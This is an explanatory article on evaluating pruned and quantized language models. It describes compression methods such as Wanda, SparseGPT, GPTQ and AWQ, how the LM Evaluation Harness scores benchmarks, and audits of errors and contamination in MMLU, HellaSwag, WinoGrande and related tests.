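# Evaluating Pruned and Quantized Language Models with Common-Sense and Knowledge Benchmarks

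## How language models are compressed and how a test harness scores them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It stores what it has learned in billions of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Compression shrinks a trained model so that it fits on cheaper hardware or runs faster. The two main forms are pruning, which removes weights, and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Both alter the model's output, so anyone who compresses a model has to show that the smaller copy still works. They usually do this by comparing the accuracy of the original (the dense model) and the compressed copy on the same few multiple-choice and word-prediction benchmarks. They most often run these benchmarks with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which the research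 group EleutherAI maintains.

If the two accuracies are close, the researchers conclude that compression did little harm. The strength of that inference depends partly on what compression does to the weights and partly on how the harness turns probabilities into right and wrong answers.

People compress language models so that they need less memory and fewer processors. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) report in *GPTQ* that the weights of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, take up 326 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. OPT-175B, an openly available model of the same size, needed five graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 3 bits per weight, it took up about 63 gigabytes and could run on one of these processors.

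Retraining a model of that size after compressing it is extremely expensive, so the best-known methods compress the trained model in one shot. They need only calibration data, a small sample of text used to measure the inputs each layer typically receives. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of crawled web pages, and the two pruning papers discussed next used the same kind of sample.

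### Pruning

Nearly all of a language model's weights are in linear layers, each of which arranges its weights in a grid. Each row of the grid produces one output by multiplying each input by the corresponding weight and adding up the products. Pruning a weight means setting it to zero, so its input no longer contributes to that output. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero.

Unstructured pruning, the finest-grained kind, can remove any individual weight. The oldest rule is to remove the smallest weights. This works on smaller networks but fails badly on large language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found that OPT-175B kept its accuracy only up to 10% sparsity under this rule and collapsed beyond 30%.

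Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, trace the failure to the inputs. In models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few internal features are about 100 times larger than the others, so a small weight can carry a great deal. They explain this with a neuron that has two inputs. Put in some numbers: the weights are 0.5 and 2, and the inputs that usually arrive are 10 and 0.1. The products are 5 and 0.2. Deleting the smaller weight throws away almost the whole output, while deleting the larger one hardly changes it. Their method, Wanda, therefore scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input:

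S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over all calibration tokens. Wanda compares the scores within each row. For 50% sparsity, it zeroes the lower-scoring half of the row's weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, also changes the survivors. It looks for a pattern of zeros M and new weights Ŵ that keep the layer's outputs on the calibration data as close as possible to the old ones, by minimising the squared error

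‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

where ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. An exact solution is out of reach for layers of this size. SparseGPT instead works through the columns in order, deletes the weights whose removal costs least, and adjusts the weights further along the same row to make up for the loss. The two methods are closer relatives than they look. Sun and colleagues show that if one ignores the correlations between inputs and drops a small stabilising term, SparseGPT's score for a weight becomes the square of Wanda's.

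Unstructured sparsity saves little time because ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. The 2:4 pattern addresses this by requiring two of every four consecutive weights to be zero. Wanda and SparseGPT produce it by zeroing the two least important weights in each group of four. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Small LLMs* that NVIDIA processors with dedicated circuits, such as the A100 and H100, run 2:4 models meaningfully faster but gain nothing from unstructured sparsity. On the Google processors they used, neither pattern made models faster. The 2:4 pattern also lowers accuracy, since a group of four may contain three weights worth keeping.

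Structured pruning is coarser still. It removes whole channels (rows or columns of the grid, with everything attached to them) or whole layers, leaving an ordinary, smaller network. Xu and colleagues applied several such methods to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters. Minitron-depth bypasses each candidate run of consecutive layers in turn, measures how much worse the model then predicts the calibration text, and removes the run that worsens prediction least. Cutting 16 layers this way left 4.5 billion parameters. Minitron-width keeps all 32 layers but drops the channels with the weakest activations, which are the values a network computes as text passes through it. In training, the shallower model ran 1.9 times as fast as the original and the narrower one 1.4 times.

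Coarse pruning damages a model more than fine pruning that removes the same share of parameters, and researchers often train a structurally pruned model further to recover lost performance. Xu and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for this. A benchmark score for such a model reflects both the pruning and the further training.

### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight by the nearest point on a coarse grid. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the basic operation as

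Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and the maximum runs over a group of weights, commonly 128 of them, that share one step size Δ. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.27 becomes 0.3. With 3 bits the step is 0.2, and the same weight becomes 0.2. The error has grown from 0.03 to 0.07. Doing this to every weight and nothing more is called round-to-nearest, the baseline that other methods try to beat.

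GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the new error as possible. It minimises the same layer-wise output error, ‖WX − ŴX‖², as SparseGPT, which borrowed much of GPTQ's algorithm. One pass can therefore both prune and quantize.

AWQ protects the important weights and leaves the others alone. Lin and colleagues observed that around 1% of the weight channels matter far more than the rest, and that these can be identified by the size of their inputs rather than the size of their weights. AWQ multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which keeps the product the same but reduces the rounding error. In the example above, doubling 0.27 gives 0.54, which rounds to 0.5 and counts as 0.25 once the input has been halved, so the error falls from 0.03 to 0.02. Too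 large a factor would raise the group's maximum and therefore the step size for all the other weights, so AWQ searches for a good compromise on the calibration data. The method is still current. *Towards Green AI* (2026), a study of the energy that quantized models use, includes it through the AutoAWQ library.

GPTQ and AWQ quantize only the weights. The label W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Other methods round the activations too, usually to 8 bits (W8A8). Weight-only methods suit text generation on a single device, where most of the time is spent fetching weights from memory.

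### Perplexity, the first yardstick

Before they turned to benchmarks, the compression papers measured how well the smaller model predicted ordinary text. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Frantar and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.34 for the uncompressed OPT-175B on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Quantizing the model to 4 bits raised its perplexity to 8.37 with GPTQ and to 10.54 with round-to-nearest. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token therefore fell from 11.99% to 11.95% with GPTQ and to 9.5% with round-to-nearest. At 3 bits, perplexity was 8.68 with GPTQ and above 7,000 with round-to-nearest,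 which means that the round-to-nearest model had stopped working.

Perplexity is fine-grained enough to distinguish close variants of a model. Lin and colleagues used it to find out which weights matter. They quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54, and then restored 1% of the channels to 16 bits. Choosing the channels with the largest inputs reduced perplexity to 11.39, while choosing them by the size of their weights reduced it only to 22.37, about the same as choosing at random. Frantar and Alistarh used perplexity to compare two ways of compressing a model to the same size. Removing half the weights and storing the rest at 4 bits takes an average of 2 bits per original weight, plus 1 bit to mark where the zeros are, so the model uses as much memory as one quantized to 3 bits. On OPT-175B, the combination gave a perplexity of 8.29, compared with 8.68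 for 3-bit quantization alone.

Frantar and colleagues chose perplexity because it reacts strongly to quantization, and called it "a very stringent accuracy metric." Frantar and Alistarh describe it as challenging and stable, and the benchmark accuracies they added as noisier but easier to interpret. Benchmark accuracy is noisier because each question is scored only as right or wrong, while every token of the test text contributes a graded number to perplexity. But nobody uses a language model to predict Wikipedia, and a prospective user can learn very little from a 0.3 rise in perplexity about which tasks will suffer. Researchers now usually report both. Sun and colleagues reported WikiText perplexity and seven benchmarks in 2023, and Xu and colleagues reported perplexity on four text collections and eight benchmarks in 2026.

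Perplexity is calculated per token, and models from different families split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities are not directly comparable. A dense model and its compressed copy normally share a tokenizer, so their perplexities can be compared. Models from different families can be compared in bits per byte, which is log₂(perplexity) times the number of tokens divided by the number of bytes. For example, a perplexity of 8.34 at 4.5 bytes per token equals 0.68 bits per byte.

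Long documents can also make perplexity misleading. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so software cuts the text into windows, and the first tokens of each window are hard to predict because little or nothing precedes them. Longer windows therefore lower the same model's perplexity. Overlapping windows reduce this effect but need more computation.

### What the harness does

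Unlike perplexity, benchmark scoring requires deciding whether an answer is correct. This is difficult because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop the harness, call this the Key Problem. The most common way around it, in the harness and elsewhere, is to fix the possible answers in advance and have the model only rank them.

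The harness defines benchmarks separately from models. A benchmark, or task, is mostly a short configuration file that specifies the dataset, the template for the prompt (the text the model receives), the possible answers and the metric. The harness treats the model and its tokenizer as a black box that takes in text and returns text or a probability. To test a compressed copy, the user therefore only has to change which model the harness runs.

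According to EleutherAI's *lm eval* page on the Python Package Index, the test harness has been used in hundreds of papers and runs the evaluations for the Open LLM Leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Dozens of volunteers and company engineers contribute to it. The May 2026 release (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, 2026) added connections to NVIDIA's and Intel's inference software, new benchmarks and many corrections.

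A task can send the model three kinds of request. A log-likelihood request returns the probability of a given continuation after a given prompt, and multiple-choice benchmarks use this kind. A rolling log-likelihood request measures the perplexity of a whole document. The harness splits the document into non-overlapping windows, so a model with a 2,048-token context processes a 4,500-token document in pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 404 tokens. A generation request has the model generate text until it reaches a stopping point.

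Generation comes closest to the way people use these models, but it brings back the Key Problem. The harness has to extract the answer from the text with search patterns, so a correct answer can be marked wrong because it is phrased unexpectedly. The result also depends on how the software picks each token, including how much randomness it allows. Log-likelihood requests require neither answer extraction nor token selection, and they work even for a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. They do require the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold but which are available to anyone compressing an open model.

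### Log-likelihood scoring step by step

Let x be the prompt and y one of the answer options. The harness computes log P(y | x), the log-likelihood of the option, as follows.

1. It joins the tokens of x and y into one sequence and leaves off the last token, since nothing has to follow it.
2. It runs the model once on this sequence. A language model predicts the next token at every position simultaneously, so one run yields a probability distribution for each token of the option.
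3. In each of these distributions it looks up the log-probability of the token that the option really has in that place.
4. It adds up these numbers.

With y₀ to y_{m−1} for the m tokens of the option, the sum is

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁), for i from 0 to m−1

The harness adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each option and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb from the air. After the prompt, the model gives "carbon" a probability of 0.5 and, after "carbon", gives "dioxide" 0.9. The natural logarithms are −0.69 and −0.11, which sum to −0.80. The option "oxygen" is a single token with a probability of 0.2, or −1.61, so the harness selects "carbon dioxide". The model generates no text, and the harness ignores words outside the options, even when one of them is a more likely start to the answer.

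This plain sum favours short options. Every further token adds another negative number, so a long answer starts at a disadvantage even when each of its words fits well. The harness and the papers that use it know several corrections:

- Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability per token. The paper that introduced GPT-3 in 2020 used this for some benchmarks and the plain sum for others.
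- Dividing by the number of bytes does the same job without depending on the tokenizer. The harness reports accuracy under this rule as acc_norm, and accuracy under the plain sum as acc.
- Subtracting the log-likelihood that the option has without the question, log P(y | x) − log P(y | null), measures how much the question raises the option's probability. The null prompt is empty or holds a placeholder such as "Answer:". Biderman and colleagues call this mutual-information rule nonstandard, and the harness offers it as acc_mutual_info.

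These rules can give different answers for the same item. Suppose option A has 4 tokens, 20 bytes and a log-likelihood of −9.0, while option B has 10 tokens, 45 bytes and a log-likelihood of −13.5. Without the question, their log-likelihoods are −13.0 and −15.0.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (acc) | −9.0 | −13.5 | A |
| Per token | −2.25 | −1.35 | B |
| Per byte (acc_norm) | −0.45 | −0.30 | B |
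| Mutual information | 4.0 | 1.5 | A |

If B is the correct answer, the model is wrong under acc and right under acc_norm, even though its probabilities are the same. One model therefore has two accuracies on the same benchmark, and a compressed model's acc is not comparable with a dense model's acc_norm.

All these rules depend only on which option scores highest. Suppose compression moves A to −10.5 and B to −12.0. A's lead has shrunk from 4.5 to 1.5, but acc still selects A, so the result does not change. If the two options had started nearly level, a much smaller shift would have reversed the answer.

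Word-prediction benchmarks have no options to rank, so the harness uses exact match under greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable token. It again runs the model once on the prompt and target together, then checks whether each target token is the most probable one in the entire vocabulary at its position. If every token passes, the model would have written exactly this target, and the item counts as correct; otherwise it counts as wrong. Each target token competes with tens of thousands of others, whereas a multiple-choice option competes only with the few alternatives the benchmark's makers chose.

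Many recent models reason before they answer, but they cannot do so under this scoring method because the harness measures each option's probability directly after the prompt. Sutawika and colleagues' release now blocks the use of a model's thinking mode with log-likelihood tasks. Earlier versions accepted the combination and failed without a warning.

### Examples and formats in the prompt

In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains the question and no solved examples. In a few-shot test, a stated number of solved examples come before the question, such as five in a "5-shot" test. The harness takes these examples from a part of the dataset reserved for them, if there is one, otherwise from the training or validation questions, and as a last resort from other test questions. Compression papers mostly report zero-shot scores. They sometimes apply the term to calibration as well. Frantar and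 colleagues stress that their results remain "zero-shot" because their method used only generic web text and no benchmark data.

Prompts also differ in how they present the options. The cloze format leaves them out. For ARC, a set of school science questions, the prompt is "Question:" followed by the question and, on a new line, "Answer:". The harness then scores the full text of each option as a continuation. In the lettered format, which comes from the knowledge test MMLU, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the harness scores only the letters. Each letter is a single token, so one run of the model is enough to score all four, and no length correction is needed. But the model must connect each letter with its option's text, and weaker models may fail to do this even when they can answer the question in the cloze format. Biderman and colleagues also describe a hybrid, which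 lists lettered options in the prompt but scores the full answer texts as continuations. The harness scored MMLU this way before version 0.4.0.

Switching formats takes a two-line change in a configuration file and can move a model's score by more than 20 percentage points. Smaller details also change between releases. The May 2026 release, for example, fixed a template for the reading test RACE that had been dropping the body of the question, and a cleaning step for the science test GPQA that had corrupted answers containing brackets. To repeat a published score, a reader therefore needs the harness version as well as the benchmark name, the number of examples and the choice between acc and acc_norm.

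## The seven benchmarks and what their questions can show

Seven benchmarks supply most of the accuracy figures in compression papers: ARC, BoolQ, PIQA, WinoGrande, LAMBADA, MMLU and HellaSwag. All of them appeared between 2016 and 2020, and most were designed for models that would first train on practice questions from the same benchmark. Biderman and colleagues describe LAMBADA, ARC and HellaSwag as "retrofitted" because other people later adapted them to today's language models, without reference code from the benchmarks' makers. The harness's settings are therefore one reasonable interpretation of each test.

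The table lists the questions that the harness scores. For four of the benchmarks, the harness uses the validation split, which developers normally use for trial runs, because the benchmarks' creators kept the test answers private.

| Benchmark | Split | Questions | Options | Score from guessing | Text that the harness scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | test | 2,376 | 4 | 25% | full answer |
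| ARC-Challenge | test | 1,172 | 4 | 25% | full answer |
| BoolQ | validation | 3,270 | 2 | 50% (always "yes": 62%) | "yes" or "no" |
| PIQA | validation | 1,838 | 2 | 50% | full solution |
| WinoGrande | validation | 1,267 | 2 | 50% | sentence after the blank |
| LAMBADA | test | 5,153 | none | about 0% | last word |
| MMLU | test | 14,042 | 4 | 25% | letter |
| HellaSwag | validation | 10,042 | 4 | 25% | full ending |

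A raw score means little without its guessing floor. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face explains how the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard puts benchmarks on a common scale:

normalized score = 100 × (score − floor) / (100 − floor)

On this scale, 75% on PIQA becomes 50, and 75% on ARC becomes 67. Compression papers usually average the raw scores, which gives the benchmarks unequal weight. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B scored about 81% on both PIQA and ARC-Easy. If compression reduced the model to guessing, it would lose 31 points on PIQA and 56 on ARC-Easy.

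### School and exam questions

Peter Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, in 2018. The questions come from American school science exams. An invented one in the same style:

*Which of these would keep soup warm for longest? a steel mug / a foam cup / a glass jar / a paper plate*

ARC's makers split its questions using two simple programs. One searched a large body of text for sentences that matched the question and an option, and the other measured how often words from the question and the option occur together. Questions that both programs got wrong went into ARC-Challenge, and the rest went into ARC-Easy. Although the programs date from 2018, Challenge is still the harder set for current small models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.1% on Easy and 53.4% on Challenge. Both sets mainly test recall of facts about the natural world, with some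 inference. The harness uses the cloze format and reports both acc and acc_norm. Biderman and colleagues mention one question with five options, so the 25% guessing baseline is very slightly off.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from exams, textbooks and quizzes that were freely available online. An invented item:

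*A 15-year-old signs a contract to buy a used car. The contract is most likely (A) void (B) enforceable (C) voidable by the minor (D) voidable by the seller*

MMLU depends on stored knowledge more than any of the other six benchmarks, although subjects such as formal logic and college mathematics also require calculation. The harness uses the lettered format. The overall result is the share of all questions answered correctly rather than the average of the 57 subject scores, and Biderman and colleagues warn that this choice can change the result by several percentage points. Professional law has 1,534 questions, about 11% of the total, but would count for under 2% in an average over subjects.

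### Everyday situations

WinoGrande descends from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. By 2019 language models answered about 90% of these correctly, and Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, set out to build a larger set with fewer accidental clues. They paid crowd workers to write pairs of nearly identical sentences in which one changed word reverses the answer. An invented pair:

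*Maria lent Joan an umbrella because _ had two.* (Maria)

*Maria lent Joan an umbrella because _ had none.* (Joan)

Each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which kept the topics varied. Three other workers checked every question, and 53,000 of the 77,000 passed. Sakaguchi and colleagues then ran a filter called AfLite, which works in rounds:

1. A language model, RoBERTa, turns each question into a list of numbers.
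2. AfLite trains 64 simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 questions. Each classifier predicts the answers to the remaining questions from those numbers.
3. If at least 75% of the predictions for a question are right, the question probably contains a statistical giveaway. AfLite deletes up to 500 such questions and starts again, until fewer than 500 qualify.

The filter left 12,282 questions, including the 1,267 in the validation split. People answer 94% of WinoGrande questions correctly. The filter often deleted only one sentence of a pair, although the pairing was what made a Winograd puzzle hard to solve by word association. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have lost their paired sentence. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) put the share at slightly more than half and object that many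 of the surviving sentences are not Winograd schemas.

Unusually, the harness scores WinoGrande by putting each name into the blank and measuring the log-likelihood of the text *after* the blank. For the first sentence above, it compares the probability of "had two" after "because Maria" with the probability of the same words after "because Joan". The scored text is the same for both names, so the scores need no correction for length. But the difference between the two log-likelihoods often comes mainly from one late word (here "two"), so it can be small. Another weakness, noted in *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), is that the method measures how natural the rest of the sentence sounds, and only indirectly which name the model prefers.

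PIQA, by Bisk and colleagues (2020), tests physical common sense. Crowd workers took ideas from a website of do-it-yourself instructions and wrote a goal with two solutions, one of which works. The makers also used AfLite to remove questions with giveaways. An invented item:

*To stop a door from squeaking: rub candle wax on the hinges / rub candle wax on the handle*

The harness puts the goal in the prompt and scores the full text of each solution. Many items depend on a fact about a material or a tool that may have been in the model's training data, so they don't clearly separate common sense from stored knowledge.

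HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, made it to replace their own earlier test, SWAG, on which people scored 88% and the language model BERT soon passed 86%. The openings and correct endings come from two sources: captions of videos in a collection called ActivityNet, and WikiHow articles. The original GPT model of 2018 wrote the wrong endings. The makers kept the ones that fooled the models of the day and then had people check the items. Humans were supposed to find the result trivial, at about 95%, while the best models of the time stayed below 50%. An invented item:

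*A man turns a bicycle upside down and loosens the rear wheel. He: lifts the wheel out and pulls off the tyre / pours the wheel into a glass / rides the bicycle up the wall / thanks the tyre and loosens the sky*

The harness scores each ending as a continuation of the opening. HellaSwag requires some knowledge of how everyday activities unfold, but it also closely resembles a language model's training task of predicting what text comes next.

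### Reading a passage and predicting a word

Compression papers often report an average over several of these tests as "common-sense reasoning". BoolQ fits the label badly. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, call it a reading comprehension dataset. They collected about 16,000 yes/no questions that people had asked of their own accord, and an annotator paired each one with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 9,427 of them for training and 3,270 for validation. An invented item:

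*The Danube rises in the Black Forest and flows to the Black Sea. Question: does the danube flow through germany? Answer:*

To answer a BoolQ question, the model has to find the relevant sentence in the passage and draw a conclusion from it. Background knowledge helps, such as knowing that the Black Forest is in Germany, but the passage supplies most of what a reader needs. The example configuration in LM Evaluation Harness' tutorial *your first task* shows the usual set-up: the prompt contains the passage, the question and "Answer:", and the harness compares the log-likelihoods of "no" and "yes". Benchmark category labels are loose; Xu and colleagues, for example, classify BoolQ as "logical reasoning".

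The 50% baseline that Xu and colleagues give for BoolQ is also misleading, because about 62% of the validation answers are "yes". A model that always answers "yes" scores about 62%, and one that always answers "no" scores 37.8%. When they removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters with three structured pruning methods and did no further training, the pruned models scored 37.9%, 37.8% and 38.8%. These scores are so close to the score for always answering "no" that the models' answers almost certainly no longer depended on the questions.

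The choice of floor also matters for models that still work. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.0% on BoolQ, and a copy that Wanda pruned to 2:4 sparsity scored 67.9%. The copy kept 56% of the original's lead over guessing if the floor is 50%, but 29% if the floor is 62%.

LAMBADA is further still from common-sense reasoning. Paperno and colleagues (2016) took passages from novels and asked people to guess the last word. They kept a passage only if readers could guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. An invented item:

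*Tomas had looked everywhere for his violin. The lesson began in ten minutes. "It was under your bed all along," said his sister, and handed him the* ___

LAMBADA requires the model to carry information across several sentences, but the task is ordinary next-word prediction. The harness uses everything up to the last space as the prompt and requires an exact match on the last word. If the model predicts "instrument" instead of "violin", the answer is marked wrong, although a human examiner might accept it. The harness also reports perplexity on the last word, so LAMBADA is partly a benchmark and partly a perplexity test like those that compression papers already run.

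According to a comment in EleutherAI's code on GitHub, OpenAI's version of LAMBADA differs in some ways from the one in the original paper, and accuracies on the two should not be compared. The harness offers both, so readers can't tell which was used if a table lists only "LAMBADA".

### Errors in the questions

MMLU has had the most careful audit. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-examine 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. The experts traced questions to their original source where they could. They checked first that the question and its options were clear, then that exactly one option was correct, and then that MMLU listed that option as the answer. More than 9% of the sample failed one of these checks. After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty,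 or about 900 of those the harness uses.

The faults are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had an error, and in 33% the listed answer was wrong. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and whoever copied them turned the second half of the question into option A and lost option D. One logic item marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas mean the same thing. The law questions assume American law without saying so. Such faults can change how models rank. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the questions but shared first place among ten leading models on those without errors.

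HellaSwag comes off much worse, but here the numbers depend on what the auditor counts as a fault. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, annotate all 10,042 validation items, and checked a subsample against human annotators. Some of the results:

| Fault | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Language errors in the opening | 30.9% |
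| Language errors in the correct ending | 24.1% |
| Language errors in a wrong ending | 68.6% |
| Wrong endings that are plainly absurd | 85.1% |
| More than one acceptable ending | 8.0% |
| A wrong ending that is better than the listed one | 1.1% |

An absurd wrong ending makes an item too easy, but the listed answer is still right. Only the last two rows describe items on which a model with good common sense could be marked wrong. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, scored 62% on the whole set, 54% where the correct ending had language errors, and 65% where a wrong ending did. It scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest of the four and 59% when it was not.

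The more damaging experiment in the same paper removed the opening and left only the four endings. On average, 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 62% to 47% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 84% to 62% for the much larger Qwen 2.5 32B, but both stayed far above the 25% expected from guessing. All ten models answered the same 18% of the items correctly without the opening. If they had been guessing independently, all ten would have been right on only about one item in a million, so these items must contain clues to the correct ending.

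Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag is a weak measure of common sense. That seems right, but the claim that the opening plays no decisive role in 68% of items is somewhat too strong. A model's prediction can be the same with or without the opening because the opening and the style of the endings favour the same option. The opening also raised the small model's score by 15 points and the large model's by 22.

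PIQA has a similar problem. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the goal from its questions, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 77.1%. On WinoGrande, the same model dropped from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is chance level. WinoGrande's answer options are short names that don't reveal the correct answer by themselves, so it does better on this test than the other two benchmarks.

WinoGrande has other weaknesses. Gevers and colleagues checked all 1,267 validation sentences and found 82 that broke the rules for such puzzles, for example through bad grammar or an answer that could be guessed from word association alone. They rewrote the others so that the blank came last, which let them score the names directly. Every model they tested did worse on the rewritten sentences. Llama 2 7B fell from 69% to 58%, and Llama 2 70B from 78% to 70%. Gevers and colleagues take this as a sign that WinoGrande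 overstates reasoning ability. But the rewriting changed both the wording and the scoring. Scoring the names directly favors common names over rare ones regardless of the sentence, and that alone could lower accuracy. Gevers and colleagues also suspect that the change of scoring explains part of the drop.

For ARC and PIQA, the best evidence comes from Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and used language models to judge them against 19 rules that educators follow when they write exam questions. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two rules. Ten commercial models then answered the questions. On items that broke two or more rules, their average accuracy was lower than on the rest:

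| Benchmark | Two or more rules broken | Fewer than two |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 86% | 89% |
| PIQA | 90% | 93% |
| MMLU | 77% | 83% |

The judges agreed only moderately with human annotators on writing errors. The best single judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Some of the rules, such as the one against "none of the above", also concern good style more than correctness. The figures are therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting broken questions. They suggest that questions from real exams, such as those in ARC and MMLU, have fewer writing errors than questions written by crowd workers or models.

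### Questions that models have already seen

A benchmark question may have appeared in a model's training data, and the model may have memorised the answer. Researchers call this contamination. Exam questions are especially at risk because students post them online as flashcards and study guides. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for exact or nearly exact copies of a sample of MMLU questions and found copies of 45% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed many copies that human annotators could find.

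The ten models scored 85% on the MMLU questions that were online and 75% on the others. On ARC the figures were 90% and 87%, and on PIQA they were nearly equal (90% and 91%). Memorisation would explain the MMLU gap, but popular study questions may also be easier or cover better-known facts. Gema and colleagues found that on faulty questions in professional law and formal logic, models matched MMLU's listed answers at least as often as on sound ones. This hints more specifically at memorisation, because it is hard to see how a model would reach a wrong listed answer by reasoning.

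WinoGrande scores, by contrast, do not seem to depend on whether the test sentences appeared in the training data. Gevers and colleagues searched RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data of the first LLaMA models, and found 22 of the validation sentences, all quoted in academic papers. The LLaMA models did not do significantly better on these, although 22 sentences are too few to rule out a modest effect. The Pile, on which the Pythia models trained, contained none of the validation sentences, but the larger Pythia models lost about as much accuracy on the rewritten sentences as other models did.

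Chizhov and colleagues doubt that contamination explains their HellaSwag results. Removing the opening left many wrong predictions unchanged too, and a model that had memorised the answers would not repeat the same mistakes.

### What faulty questions do to a comparison

Most of these audits test whether a benchmark ranks different models fairly. A dense model and its compressed copy are a special case, because they were trained on the same text and are tested on the same faulty questions. If MMLU's answer key is wrong and both models give the right answer, both lose the point and the gap between them does not change. A memorised answer that both models still reproduce also leaves the gap unchanged. A benchmark that measures common sense poorly can therefore still be of some use for detecting damage from compression.

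Question errors don't cancel completely when a compressed model is compared with the dense original. Faulty questions can shrink the measured gap. If compression lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points on the sound questions in MMLU and changes nothing on the faulty 6.49%, the measured loss is 4.7 points. A wrong answer key can also raise the compressed model's score, because a model that no longer knows the right answer may pick the listed one by accident and gain a point that the dense model missed. These effects are small on MMLU as a whole but could be large in virology.

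When a question has two equally good answers, the dense model gives both nearly the same probability, so a tiny change in the weights can reverse its choice. The reversal is about as likely to gain a point as to lose one, so these questions add noise to the gap between the dense and compressed models' scores without biasing it.

In the worst case, all 82 sentences that Gevers and colleagues rejected are coin tosses, and the dense and compressed models' answers to them are independent. On each sentence, the compressed model then gains a point over the dense one with probability 1/4, loses one with probability 1/4, and otherwise scores the same. The variance is 1/2 per sentence and 41 for all 82, so the typical chance difference is √41, or about 6 sentences. That is 0.5 percentage points on WinoGrande's 1,267 questions. The real figure must be lower, since many of the 82 are not coin tosses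 and a compressed model usually favors the same answer as the original. Still, some compression papers rank methods by differences of this size.

Questions with giveaways can hide damage altogether. If Gemma 3 12B can score 77% on PIQA without seeing the goal, a compressed copy that could no longer connect a solution to its goal might also score about 77%, as long as it could still tell which sentence sounds more natural. The real floor for measuring whether a model connects solutions to goals is therefore 77% rather than the official guessing floor of 50%, and the dense model scores only 9 points above it. On HellaSwag, the same dense model scored 79.2% with the opening and 64.6% without it. A compressed model's score just below the dense model's is therefore weaker evidence that its common sense is intact than the score's distance from the guessing floor suggests.

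Compression may affect answers a model memorised through contamination differently from those it has to work out, but none of these audits shows whether it does. Benchmarks such as MMLU understate the damage to the model's other answers if memorised ones survive better, and overstate it if memorised ones are more fragile.

### Why compression papers still use these tests

Most of these benchmarks are now too easy for stronger models. When Hugging Face rebuilt its leaderboard in 2024, it dropped HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC because models were reaching the human baseline on them. Compression researchers still use these benchmarks. In 2026, for example, Xu and colleagues used WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA, both parts of ARC and BoolQ, along with two other science tests.

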